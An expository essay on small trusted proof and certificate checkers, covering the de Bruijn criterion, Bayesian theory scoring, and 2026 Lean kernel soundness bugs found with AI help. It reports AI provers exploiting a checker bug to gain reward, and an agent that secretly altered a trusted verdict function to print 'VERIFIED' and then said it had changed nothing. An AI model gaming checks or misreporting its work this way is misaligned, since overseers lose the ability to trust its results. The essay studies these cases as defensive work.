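# Small trusted checkers for untrusted machine reasoning: the de Bruijn criterion and the scoring of theories

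## What a small trusted checker is, and what it means to score a theory

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or another program writes the proof in a formal language, and the assistant checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules. In most of these systems, one small component, the kernel, alone determines which proofs pass. Errors in the rest of the system can't let a false theorem through, so an unreliable program, such as a language model, can search for proofs with little risk. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) uses the kernel of the proof assistant Lean to check AI-written mathematics, and bases trust on the kernel and the statement being proved, "never on the model that produced the proof".

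Most scientific claims are not theorems. A scientist usually has several theories that could explain the same data and wants to know how much the data support each. Probability theory offers a standard score for this, and AI systems can now propose theories and compute their scores. It is much less settled whether a small program could check those scores as a kernel checks proofs.

### Finding and checking

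Finding the factors of 8,051 takes trying one divisor after another, but checking that 83 and 97 are factors takes a single multiplication. The gap is wider with proofs. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) points out that provability is undecidable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary statement and always determine whether a proof of it exists. Whether a given text is a proof of a given statement is decidable. The checker tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and then it stops.

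In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn compared a program that finds proofs to a professor and a program that checks them to a student. He observed that the professor does the harder work but chooses the topics, while the student has to understand whatever is taught. A prover that handles only some kinds of problem can still be useful, but a checker has to accept every correct proof in its language and reject everything else.

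### The de Bruijn criterion

Around 1967, de Bruijn designed Automath, a formal language for mathematics with a program to check texts written in it. It had no automation, so users had to spell out every detail. In the early 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting tested it by translating a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, without simplifying or modernising anything. The test succeeded, and by de Bruijn's account, memory was a problem but speed never was, and the length of the formal text grew only in proportion to Landau's.

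The checking program can have bugs too, so people need a reason to trust it. De Bruijn's answer was that even when a formal proof runs to megabytes, the checker can be small enough for a logician to read, because it only has to implement a few logical rules. Henk Barendregt named this the de Bruijn criterion in a 1997 article. *On Kernel Size*, by pqnelson, quotes a passage from that article requiring that proofs be public and that people be able to verify the checker "by hand". The 2005 formulation by Barendregt and Wiedijk puts more weight on independence. Someone who doesn't believe a report that a proof passed can run a small checker of their own on it. The system that found the proof therefore has to export it in a form that other people's programs can read.

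A smaller checker is likely to contain fewer bugs. In *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, a grant proposal from some years ago, Wiedijk put ordinary production software at about two bugs per thousand lines and software for NASA's space missions at about 0.1. The proposal listed kernels from 700 lines (HOL Light) through 5,000 (Isabelle) to 14,000 (Coq). At the production rate, the smallest would have one or two bugs and the largest 28. Kernel authors are hopefully more careful than that, but an outsider can still read 700 lines skeptically.

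### What remains in the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to deserve belief. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to find out how small it can get in a real application, proof-carrying code. An untrusted supplier sends a machine-language program with a proof that it never executes an illegal instruction or accesses memory outside an allowed range. The recipient checks the proof before running the program.

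The Princeton checker has 2,668 lines. Only 803 of them are C code, and 167 of those do the logical checking. The team used no library functions because libraries have bugs that an attacker might exploit. The other 1,865 lines are axioms and definitions, more than half of which describe what each instruction does on a Sparc processor. These lines must also be trusted. If the definition of "safe" is wrong, the checker will correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem, which, as Appel and colleagues point out, does no good.

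About 70 percent of this very small trusted base is a statement of what the theorem means, and no proof can establish that its description of the chip matches the actual chip. The proofs, including their internal lemmas and definitions, don't have to be trusted, however long they are.

De Bruijn also worried about the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, which might make an error without visibly breaking down. He saw no way to get an absolute guarantee and claimed only that computers do mechanical checking better than people do. He also had little interest in systems that certify themselves. He compared them to a narrator who tells a story and then assures us in the same convincing tone that it is true, and wrote that we should prefer to get support from somebody else.

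### Keeping the theorem and throwing away the proof

In 1972 Robin Milner built a proof checker at Stanford called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). It stored complete proofs, which soon reached the limit of the machine's memory. For its successor, which he began in Edinburgh around 1973, Milner decided to store only the theorems and discard their proofs. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

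To prevent a buggy program from reporting a theorem it never proved, Milner made "theorem" a separate data type in the programming language and let only the kernel create values of that type. The kernel supplies the axioms as ready-made theorems and the rules of inference as functions. One of these functions takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", or an error if the two inputs do not fit together. Code outside the kernel can call these functions in any order and any number of times, but the language's type checker blocks every other way of creating a value of type "theorem". A bug outside the kernel can therefore make the search fail or run forever, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

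Lawrence Paulson, who worked on LCF's successors in Cambridge, argues in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that the LCF architecture is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, not a way of meeting it. His reason is that an LCF system keeps no proof that a sceptic could take away and check, so the sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. In return, the system does not have to store proofs, which still matters because proofs have grown about as fast as computers. Wiedijk's proposal counts HOL Light and Isabelle, both of the LCF family, among the systems that satisfy the criterion. On this looser reading, a small kernel is enough. The stricter reading is the useful one when the party making a claim and the party checking it do not trust each other's machines.

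A small kernel can also be wrong. Early versions of HOL, a descendant of LCF, had rules for introducing new definitions that, in Gordon's words, seemed "obviously correct". Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that the rules were unsound. A user could define a constant by a formula that was true for some types and false for others, and then prove the constant equal to both true and false. Because the kernel was small, there were few places to look for the error, and the repair only required adding some side conditions to the rules. Andrew Pitts then proved informally that the corrected rules could not introduce a contradiction.

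Paulson also objects that both designs ignore the proof as a human would read it. He wants proof scripts to state their intermediate claims plainly, partly because mathematicians may want assurance that does not depend on computers, and partly because readers of a legible proof can notice a wrong definition when the steps do not go as they expect. This is about the only defence anyone has offered against the "wrong theorem" problem, and it relies on human readers rather than a kernel.

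### Scoring two theories of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets, in order, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, which makes eight heads and two tails. One theory is that the coin is fair. Another is that the coin has a fixed bias t, the probability of heads, and we know only that t lies between 0 and 1.

The likelihood is the probability that a theory with fixed parameters gives to the observed data. The fair-coin theory has no free parameters and gives each toss probability 1/2, so the sequence of ten tosses has probability (1/2)^10 = 1/1024.

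The likelihood of the unknown-bias theory depends on its parameter t, the probability of heads. Each head contributes a factor of t and each tail a factor of 1 − t, so the likelihood of eight heads and two tails is t^8(1 − t)^2. At t = 0.8, the best possible fit, this is about 1/149, nearly seven times the likelihood under the fair-coin theory. But it would be unfair to score the theory by its best case, because it allowed any value of t and did not predict 0.8.

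To deal with this, the theory has to include a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of t was before the tosses. Since t varies continuously, the prior takes the form of a density, a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. Here the density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so that t has, for instance, a probability of 0.2 of lying between 0.7 and 0.9. The marginal likelihood is then the average of the likelihood over the prior:

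∫₀¹ t^8(1 − t)^2 dt = ∫₀¹ (t^8 − 2t^9 + t^10) dt = 1/9 − 1/5 + 1/11 = 1/495.

For a heads and b tails the same integral is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, a formula that Levy (2007), in *Linguistics 251 lecture 9 notes*, uses for a similar comparison. The ratio of the two scores is 1024/495, so the data favour the unknown-bias theory by about 2.07 to 1. That is weak support. A different count of heads would have changed the verdict:

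| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 2.71 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | 1.29 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | 2.07 to 1 for unknown bias |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | 93 to 1 for unknown bias |

At five or seven heads, the fair-coin theory scores higher than the unknown-bias theory, although the latter includes the fair coin as a special case and can always fit at least as well. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, explains that a theory's probabilities over all possible data sets must add up to 1, so a flexible theory spreads its probability thinly. He gives a more extreme example with the number sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which both the rule "add 4" and a certain cubic formula with fractional coefficients fit perfectly. Averaged over the parameters that each kind of rule allows,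 the marginal likelihood, which MacKay calls the "evidence", is about forty million times higher for the arithmetic progression, with no separate penalty for complexity.

Getting the probability of a theory from the ratio of marginal likelihoods requires a prior over the theories. The posterior odds, the odds after seeing the data, equal the prior odds times the ratio. With the same ratio, someone who started out undecided between the two theories now gives the unknown bias a probability of about 0.67, while someone who started with odds of 99 to 1 that the coin was fair now puts them at about 48 to 1.

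The priors inside a theory also affect its score. If the second theory had been that the coin leans towards heads, with t uniform between 0.5 and 1, the same ten tosses would have favoured it by about 4 to 1. MacKay's reply is that inference without assumptions does not exist. That is reasonable, but it means that a score always applies to a theory together with its priors, and both must be stated before anyone can check it.

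### The theory as a program

A probabilistic program is a program that draws random values and conditions on data, and so defines a probability distribution. The unknown-bias theory takes three lines:

```
t ~ Uniform(0, 1)                    # draw a bias
for x in [H, H, T, H, H, H, H, T, H, H]:
    observe x from Coin(t)           # heads has probability t
```

The first line is the prior. The `observe` line multiplies the weight of the current run by the probability of a toss that has already happened, given the t that this run drew. A run that draws t = 0.8 ends with weight 1/149, and a run that draws t = 0.1 ends with a weight close to zero. The average weight over all possible runs is the marginal likelihood, 1/495. Replacing the first line with `t = 1/2` gives the fair-coin theory.

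This form is attractive for checking a theory because the assumptions are all in the text, and short programs can express quite complicated assumptions. An easy way to compute the score is to run the program many times and average the weights. For the coin, a thousand runs give an answer that is typically off by about 4 percent, and each new batch gives a slightly different answer.

Larger theories are harder to score because many contain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that the calculation must sum or integrate over. Suppose the person tossing had two coins and might have switched between them at any point. The coin used at each toss is a latent variable, and there are 1,024 possible combinations for ten tosses and about 10^30 for a hundred. For some theories, algebra reduces the sum to a short calculation, as it does for independent tosses. For many others, no known exact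 method finishes in reasonable time, so people use approximations whose errors are hard to judge.

### From proofs to scores

Scientist AI, a proposed design in which a neural network scores theories that people can read, would have an untrusted process make these approximations. A number from such a process is worth little on its own. De Bruijn discussed a related case, a computer search that ends by printing that some combinatorial problem has 24,103 solutions. He held that the printout would not be a proof, even if the program, the compiler and the operating system had all been proved correct. At most there would be a proof that *if* an ideal run of the program gives 24,103, then that is the number of solutions. But he thought that in many such cases a machine could turn the search into an ordinary proof, which a checker could then check.

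For the coin, this is easy. Along with its score of 1/495, an untrusted system can supply the function t^9/9 − t^10/5 + t^11/11. The checker differentiates it, which is mechanical for a polynomial, and confirms that the result is t^8(1 − t)^2. Then it subtracts the value at 0 from the value at 1, in exact fractions, to check the score. It doesn't matter how the system found the function. Checking an integral by differentiation takes almost no ingenuity, even when finding it takes a lot, so the asymmetry between finding and checking still holds, at least here.

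But the trusted base is again full of definitions. Someone has to trust that the three-line program corresponds to that integral, that the list of tosses is accurate, and that the tosses were independent. The choice of theories is also open to doubt. After seeing the data, anybody can write down a third theory on which t is exactly 0.8. Its marginal likelihood is 1/149, the highest of the three, and a checker would rightly confirm the figure. Any suspicion about that theory has to be reflected in its prior probability, which a calculation on ten tosses cannot supply.

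The coin is about as easy as such problems get. An AI system that proposes theories of a disease or a particle collision will produce programs with many latent variables and integrals that can't be solved exactly, so its scores will be estimates. Could a checker small enough for a person to read in an afternoon confirm those estimates?

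## The Lean kernel and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In 2026, people working with AI models got the Lean kernel to accept false theorems several times, once as a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. A small checker should work best on proofs, because every step is either right or wrong and nobody has to estimate anything. A kernel is supposed to reject false proofs however unreliable the search that produced them, and these episodes test it against searches that are good at finding flaws in the checker itself.

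### From a tactic script to a proof term

Few people write Lean proofs in the form that the kernel reads. They write tactics, which are commands for breaking a goal into easier ones. Here is a tactic proof that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h          -- call the hypothesis h
  constructor      -- split the goal into q and p
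  · exact h.2      -- q is the second half of h
  · exact h.1      -- p is the first half
```

Lean runs this script and builds a proof term from it, in this case `fun h => And.intro h.2 h.1`. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type, so checking a proof means checking types, much as a compiler does. The kernel works out that h has type p ∧ q, so h.2 has type q and h.1 has type p. `And.intro` turns a proof of q and a proof of p into a proof of q ∧ p. The whole term therefore has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which is the theorem's statement, and the kernel accepts it. If the script had produced `And.intro h.1 h.2`, the types would not have matched. A tactic can be a program of any length, and a language model can write the script, because the kernel checks only the term.

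The expression `h.2` is a projection, which takes one field out of a structure. Lean stores a projection as the structure's name (here `And`), the field's number and the value `h`. A checker has to confirm that `h` is an `And`.

The kernel also checks declarations of new types. A user declares a type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. The kernel then generates the rules for computing with the type and doing induction over it. Accepting a bad declaration can make the logic contradictory, meaning that someone can prove `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Every proposition follows from `False`, so anyone who wants to break a kernel looks for a proof of it.

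### Ticks, axioms and hostile files

Two blue ticks beside a theorem in the editor mean that the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, that is enough for everyday work. But the proof may depend on an earlier theorem with a gap in its proof, or on an axiom that someone made up. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, and a finished proof should depend only on Lean's three standard ones.

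While using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review, the security firm Trail of Bits found a case where this matters. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a few lines of Lean that get the blue ticks for a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The “proof” uses native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a computation to machine code, runs it and accepts the result without checking it. When a program requests one byte of a string at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. This makes the empty string equal to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault here, and the axiom report shows an extra axiom for the native computation.

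Independent checkers cannot check a native computation, because they don't have Lean's compiler. The strictest checking therefore rules out a much faster way of proving things by calculation, and so covers fewer proofs.

James E. Hanson's exploit from January 2026 is harder to detect, because its axiom report looks clean. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) describes a program inside the proof file that places a "natural number" with the value −4,294,967,296 in memory. The kernel's special fast code for natural-number arithmetic mishandles this object, so the kernel accepts both that the number is not greater than 2^63 − 1 and that it is not less than or equal to 2^63 − 1. The result is another proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The exploit also got past lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel, and SafeVerify, another tool for checking untrusted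 proofs.

In the same discussion, Henrik Böving explained that the way people normally run Lean is fast but assumes a well-meaning user. The kernel assumes that the objects in its memory are well formed, and he thought it would be very hard to make it safe against someone who corrupts them. Comparator, the tool he was defending, treats the submitted files as hostile. It builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as text, and then runs the kernel outside the sandbox to check the exported proof. The export wrote Hanson's impossible number as an ordinary 4,294,967,296, and the proof failed.

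A user of Comparator also supplies a trusted "challenge" file with the theorem to be proved and a list of permitted axioms. The tool checks that the submitted proof proves that theorem and not one that only looks like it. The Lean manual recommends Comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

Comparator can also run the exported proof through a second kernel, usually nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Another independent checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that it can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel, and proves parts of the checker correct. Running an exported proof through somebody else's checker puts the stricter reading of the de Bruijn criterion into practice.

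### Rewarding a search for acceptance

A search process that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts is also rewarded for exploiting a kernel bug, which an honest mathematician would hit only by bad luck. Lean before version 4.20 had a bug that let the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful lemma, report success without the usual kernel check. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) count at least three claimed proofs by the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug, and warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the model did use the bug without being told about it.

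On 22 July 2026, the developers released Lean 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject a certain kind of declaration when it contained a free variable, a placeholder that nothing defines. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has cruder ways to cheat. Comparator was not vulnerable to this attack.

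### How the Collatz proof got through

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no gaps, and the kernel accepted it.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan cut the file down to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

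The bug was in the code for nested inductive types. A type is nested if its own values appear inside some other container type, as in a tree whose nodes hold boxes of trees. A simplified example:

```
inductive Box (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Box α n            -- n plays no part in the contents

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box Tree e → Tree    -- e: some expression of type Nat
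```

`Box` has two parameters, the type α of its contents and a number n. The constructor `mk` takes a value of type α but never uses n, which makes n a phantom parameter.

To handle `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Box Tree e` with a temporary auxiliary type. It copies the constructors of `Box`, replacing α with `Tree`, and type-checks the copy. Because n is a phantom parameter, e does not appear in the copy, so the kernel never checks it. An attacker can therefore use an ill-typed expression as e. Lean's ordinary front end would catch the error, but a program running inside Lean can send the declaration directly to the kernel.

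The nonsense expression in Kumar's file was a projection. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) describes it as taking a field out of a value of one type as if the value belonged to an unrelated type. Once the kernel accepts the declaration, it treats the two types as interchangeable in a place where they are not, which lets the author prove `False`. The proof uses no suspicious axioms, so `#print axioms` shows nothing wrong. Comparator did not catch the error either, because the exported text contained exactly what the kernel failed to check.

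A second kernel should have caught this. Nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped. But a version from one week earlier had a bug of its own, and did not verify the structure name stored in a projection. The expression in the unchecked position was a projection with the wrong structure name, so that version of nanoda looked at it and found nothing wrong. (VulnCheck's record attributes the missing projection check to Lean's kernel as well, which does not fit de Moura's account.)

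The combination is not much of a coincidence, because the official kernel ignored that position and an attacker could fill it with whatever would fool the other checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that the kernel bug could be combined in this way with any unrelated bug in an external checker.

Someone still had to know about the nanoda bug. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and it had been fixed, a week before the Lean report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had recently become good enough to find them. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is ported from the official code.

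VulnCheck lists every Lean version before 4.32.2 as affected. If that is right, the hole had been in the kernel since at least the first stable release of Lean 4 in September 2023, and human readers evidently missed it for almost three years, even though the kernel is the one part of the system that is supposed to be small enough for people to audit.

### More kernels, more tests

The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Besides fixes for the July bugs, these include fixes for three more soundness bugs, one of which affected Comparator users who did not also run an external checker. The other two did not affect Comparator users. The remaining changes are precautions or address possible problems.

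The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, lists three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models.

One bug was in a cache. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal, and its test never accepts a false equality but sometimes misses a true one. It may confirm A = B and B = C but not A = C. The cache put all three in one group, so the result for A and C depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. A crafted file could exploit that inconsistency to get contradictory rules for a type.

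Another bug could allow data to be extracted from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so someone who could extract data from them could take a proof containing 0 and an "equal" one containing 1 and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel therefore forbids extracting data from proofs. But when it could not determine whether a type was a proposition, it treated the type as if it were not one instead of rejecting the term, and so did not apply the ban.

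The third was in memory management. Lean counts the references to each object in 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory an attacker could push the count past its maximum. Lean would then free memory that was still in use, and the attacker could exploit this to produce a false proof.

| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom parameters (July) | Does not have the bug, but an older version accepted the Collatz file | Has the bug |
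| Equality cache (September) | Rejects the known exploits | Not reported |
| Data from proofs (September) | Accepts the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Reference count (September) | Unaffected | Not reported |

De Moura replied that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date, since the Collatz attack needed a different bug in each. The organisation that develops Lean also promised more testing and more independent kernels. September's bugs partly support his argument, since nanoda stopped two of the three. The other let a single false proof past both kernels, which his argument seems to rule out. Nanoda and lean4lean each failed on a bug that the other handled, so a third kernel would have helped, but only if the relevant part was not copied from the first.

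The Lean Kernel Arena now publicly tests checkers on proofs that they should accept or reject, and anyone can contribute a test. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same checker, in languages from Rust to COBOL and TeX. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one, so an independent kernel can still be unsound. Lean4lean also wrongly rejected some valid proofs, which is inconvenient but can't make anyone believe a false theorem.

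A perfect score only means that a kernel resists the attacks people have thought of so far, but the tests accumulate. Checking a proof with a second kernel also takes little processor time. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of mathlib, compared with 16 for nanoda and 40 for lean4lean.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

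Checking a proof with more kernels does not detect a formal statement that differs from what its author meant. A problem in ProverBench, a set of 325 Lean problems for testing AI provers, concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the informal text gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 satisfy the equation, since both sides are 16. Then u = 2, and the formula gives 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The informal text had swapped x and u. The correct left-hand side is u + x√3, which gives 2 + √3, the first power. The Lean version added a second error by omitting the condition u = y − 2x, so u could be any integer.

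No prover can solve that problem, but other mistakes make a problem too easy. An earlier version of a problem in CombiBench, another of these test sets, described the smallest period of a sequence by a condition that nothing can satisfy. Anything follows from impossible assumptions, so the theorem had a trivial proof, and a kernel would have been right to accept it. Lean's conventions for arithmetic can also cause mistakes. Every operation has to return a value, so Lean defines 2/0, the square root of −1 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0.

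Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such hazards and ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, which produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that may be harmless, such as 1,518 divisions where the program could not confirm that the divisor is never zero. Only 398 findings come with mechanical proof of a defect, and half of those are axioms in ProverBench, statements that the file assumes and a prover could then cite. The audit also counts copies and subsets of the same benchmark separately, so neither total is an error rate.

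The mechanical count probably misses most of the real errors. In ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, the programs proved five defects. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 ProofNet formalizations, found 104 that were mathematically false and another 100 that were not false but did not match the original exercise. The two audits may have used different versions of ProofNet, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* found that the formal and informal statements disagreed in more than half of miniF2F, a popular collection of competition problems.

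These errors distort AI provers' scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven defects and gave them to two provers, which solved none. After the team corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where many of the errors had made problems easier, corrections lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and its overall score may then look reasonable only because they offset each other.

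Language models can help find bad statements, but not yet reliably. On 92 problems for which Ammanamanchi and colleagues had reliable labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but only about a quarter of its error reports were correct. It did worst on errors in the informal problem, and next worst on mistranslated goals and assumptions, where the model has to understand the problem's intended meaning.

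A prover sometimes exposes a bad formal statement by proving it too easily. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of number 124 in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the trivial proof turned up. An easy proof reveals such an error only if somebody gets suspicious and rereads the statement. A long, difficult proof of a slightly weakened theorem would not attract the same attention.

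The same problem arises whenever people turn words into a formal object, such as when they write a scientific theory as a probabilistic program. Comparator reduces this problem for proofs, because the prover cannot change the statement in the challenge file. But someone still has to write that file correctly, and a single line in it may depend on hundreds of definitions. If there is any doubt, the Lean Language Reference recommends examining the statement and all the definitions it refers to, including custom notation that could make the statement look like a different theorem.

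## Solver certificates, from satisfiability to counting

A Lean proof is one kind of certificate, extra output from an untrusted process that lets a checker confirm the process's answer. A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies a certificate with every answer. The most widely used ones answer yes-or-no questions, but some now certify numbers, including probabilities.

### Short certificates for yes, long ones for no

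A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies the formula. The formula is usually a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", and each clause must have at least one true part. If a satisfying assignment exists, it is the certificate. A checker substitutes the values and goes through the clauses once.

If the answer is no, there is no assignment to show, so the solver has to write down a trace of its reasoning. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example:

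1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The trace has two steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, and clause 2 would then fail. Step 6 cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 requires x to be true, so clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. Each step names the clauses it needs, in order, so the checker never has to search. Philipp's formal specification of this format, LRAT, takes 26 lines.

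But a trace can be enormous. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that however one divides the positive whole numbers into two parts, at least one part contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which the team checked by machine. They also published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof. This still fits the de Bruijn criterion, which does not limit the length of a proof. Nobody knows a way to give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

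### Checkers written by AI agents

In work from November 2026, Philipp mainly asks whether AI agents can write the checkers too. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote checkers for SAT solvers, SMT solvers (which also handle arithmetic and other theories) and solvers of rule-based logic programs. A human chose what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human read the code or the proofs.

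For most certificate formats, the agents wrote a reference checker in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and a faster one in Rust. They verified the Rust code with Verus, a tool that translates a program and its specification into queries for the SMT solver z3. To avoid trusting z3, they then ran the checkers on z3's answers about the checkers' own code. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed, in about the time Verus itself had needed. The checkers also accepted 206 SAT proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes and the certificates from 15,662 of the 15,693 runs in which the logic-program solver clingo produced one. Philipp designed the z3 format around these packages, which makes its 100 percent pass rate less impressive, and he doesn't claim that the format would cover Verus code in general.

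The trusted base still includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic. It also includes about 5,000 lines of specification, which a human reviews, and nearly 10,000 lines of parsers, drivers and other tools, which no human has read. One agent, told to attack the system, changed the trusted function that prints the verdict so that it could print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, then reported that it had created nothing. The automatic checks missed the change. The first fix froze the text of each trusted function, but two variants of the attack still worked, so the system now freezes whole files.

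The existing tools did worse. Three proof checkers accepted invalid proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One of them, drat-trim, reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it read −010 as −8. Four solvers gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. A fifth, Sundance, ignored the commands that withdraw an assumption, so it proved that x cannot equal both 1 and 2 even though the input had already withdrawn x = 1. Philipp's verified checker accepts that proof because it is correct for the problem in which x = 1 is still assumed.

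In a proposed Linux version of proof-carrying code, the kernel checks safety certificates for users' programs. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in the roughly 5,000 lines of C that check these certificates. The code accepted some proof steps without checking them, and a forged certificate could get an unsafe program approved. Their replacement, which they proved correct in Lean, rejects the forgeries and runs 1.3 times faster overall.

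### Counting is inference

A model counter determines how many assignments satisfy a formula. With weights, the same calculation gives a probability. Suppose a machine fails if either of two parts fails, and the parts fail independently with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Let x1 mean that the first part fails and x2 that the second does. The formula "x1 or x2" then describes the failure of the machine, and three of the four assignments satisfy it. The weight of an assignment is the product of the probabilities of its values, so the weighted count is

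0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

If we observe that the machine failed, 0.28 is the marginal likelihood of this small theory. The states of the two parts are its latent variables, and the count sums over them. The assignments in which the first part failed have total weight 0.1, so the posterior probability that the first part failed is 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36.

Weighted counting can also handle dependence between variables. If the second part fails more often once the first has failed, the formula can include a separate coin for each case and clauses that select the right one. Weighted counting therefore covers exact inference in any model with finitely many discrete variables. It doesn't cover a continuous parameter, such as the unknown bias of a coin, for which a checker can generally verify only bounds.

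Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Take a network with a variable for each point and, for each link, a clause that forbids choosing both of its ends. Choosing no points satisfies every clause, but nobody knows a fast general method for counting the permitted choices. Each clause has only two literals, and *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) points out that satisfiability is tractable for such formulas but counting is not.

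A single satisfying assignment proves that a formula has a solution, but proving that it has exactly 10^20 solutions by listing them takes 10^20 entries and a proof that the list is complete. A count of zero means the formula is unsatisfiable, so certificates for counts must be at least as powerful as unsatisfiability traces, which can already run to terabytes. There is no known way to keep certificates for counts short in general.

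### Certifying an exact count

Bryant and colleagues certify counts by having an untrusted program, the knowledge compiler D4, rewrite the formula in a form that is easy to count. In this form, the two sides of an "or" can never both be true, and the parts of an "and" have no variables in common. The probability of an "or" is then the sum of the probabilities of its sides, and the probability of an "and" is the product. "x1 or x2" breaks the rule for "or", since both parts of the machine can fail together. The compiler can turn it into

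x1, or (not x1 and x2),

which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. For a large formula, the result is a graph whose nodes share common pieces, and a single pass through the graph gives the count.

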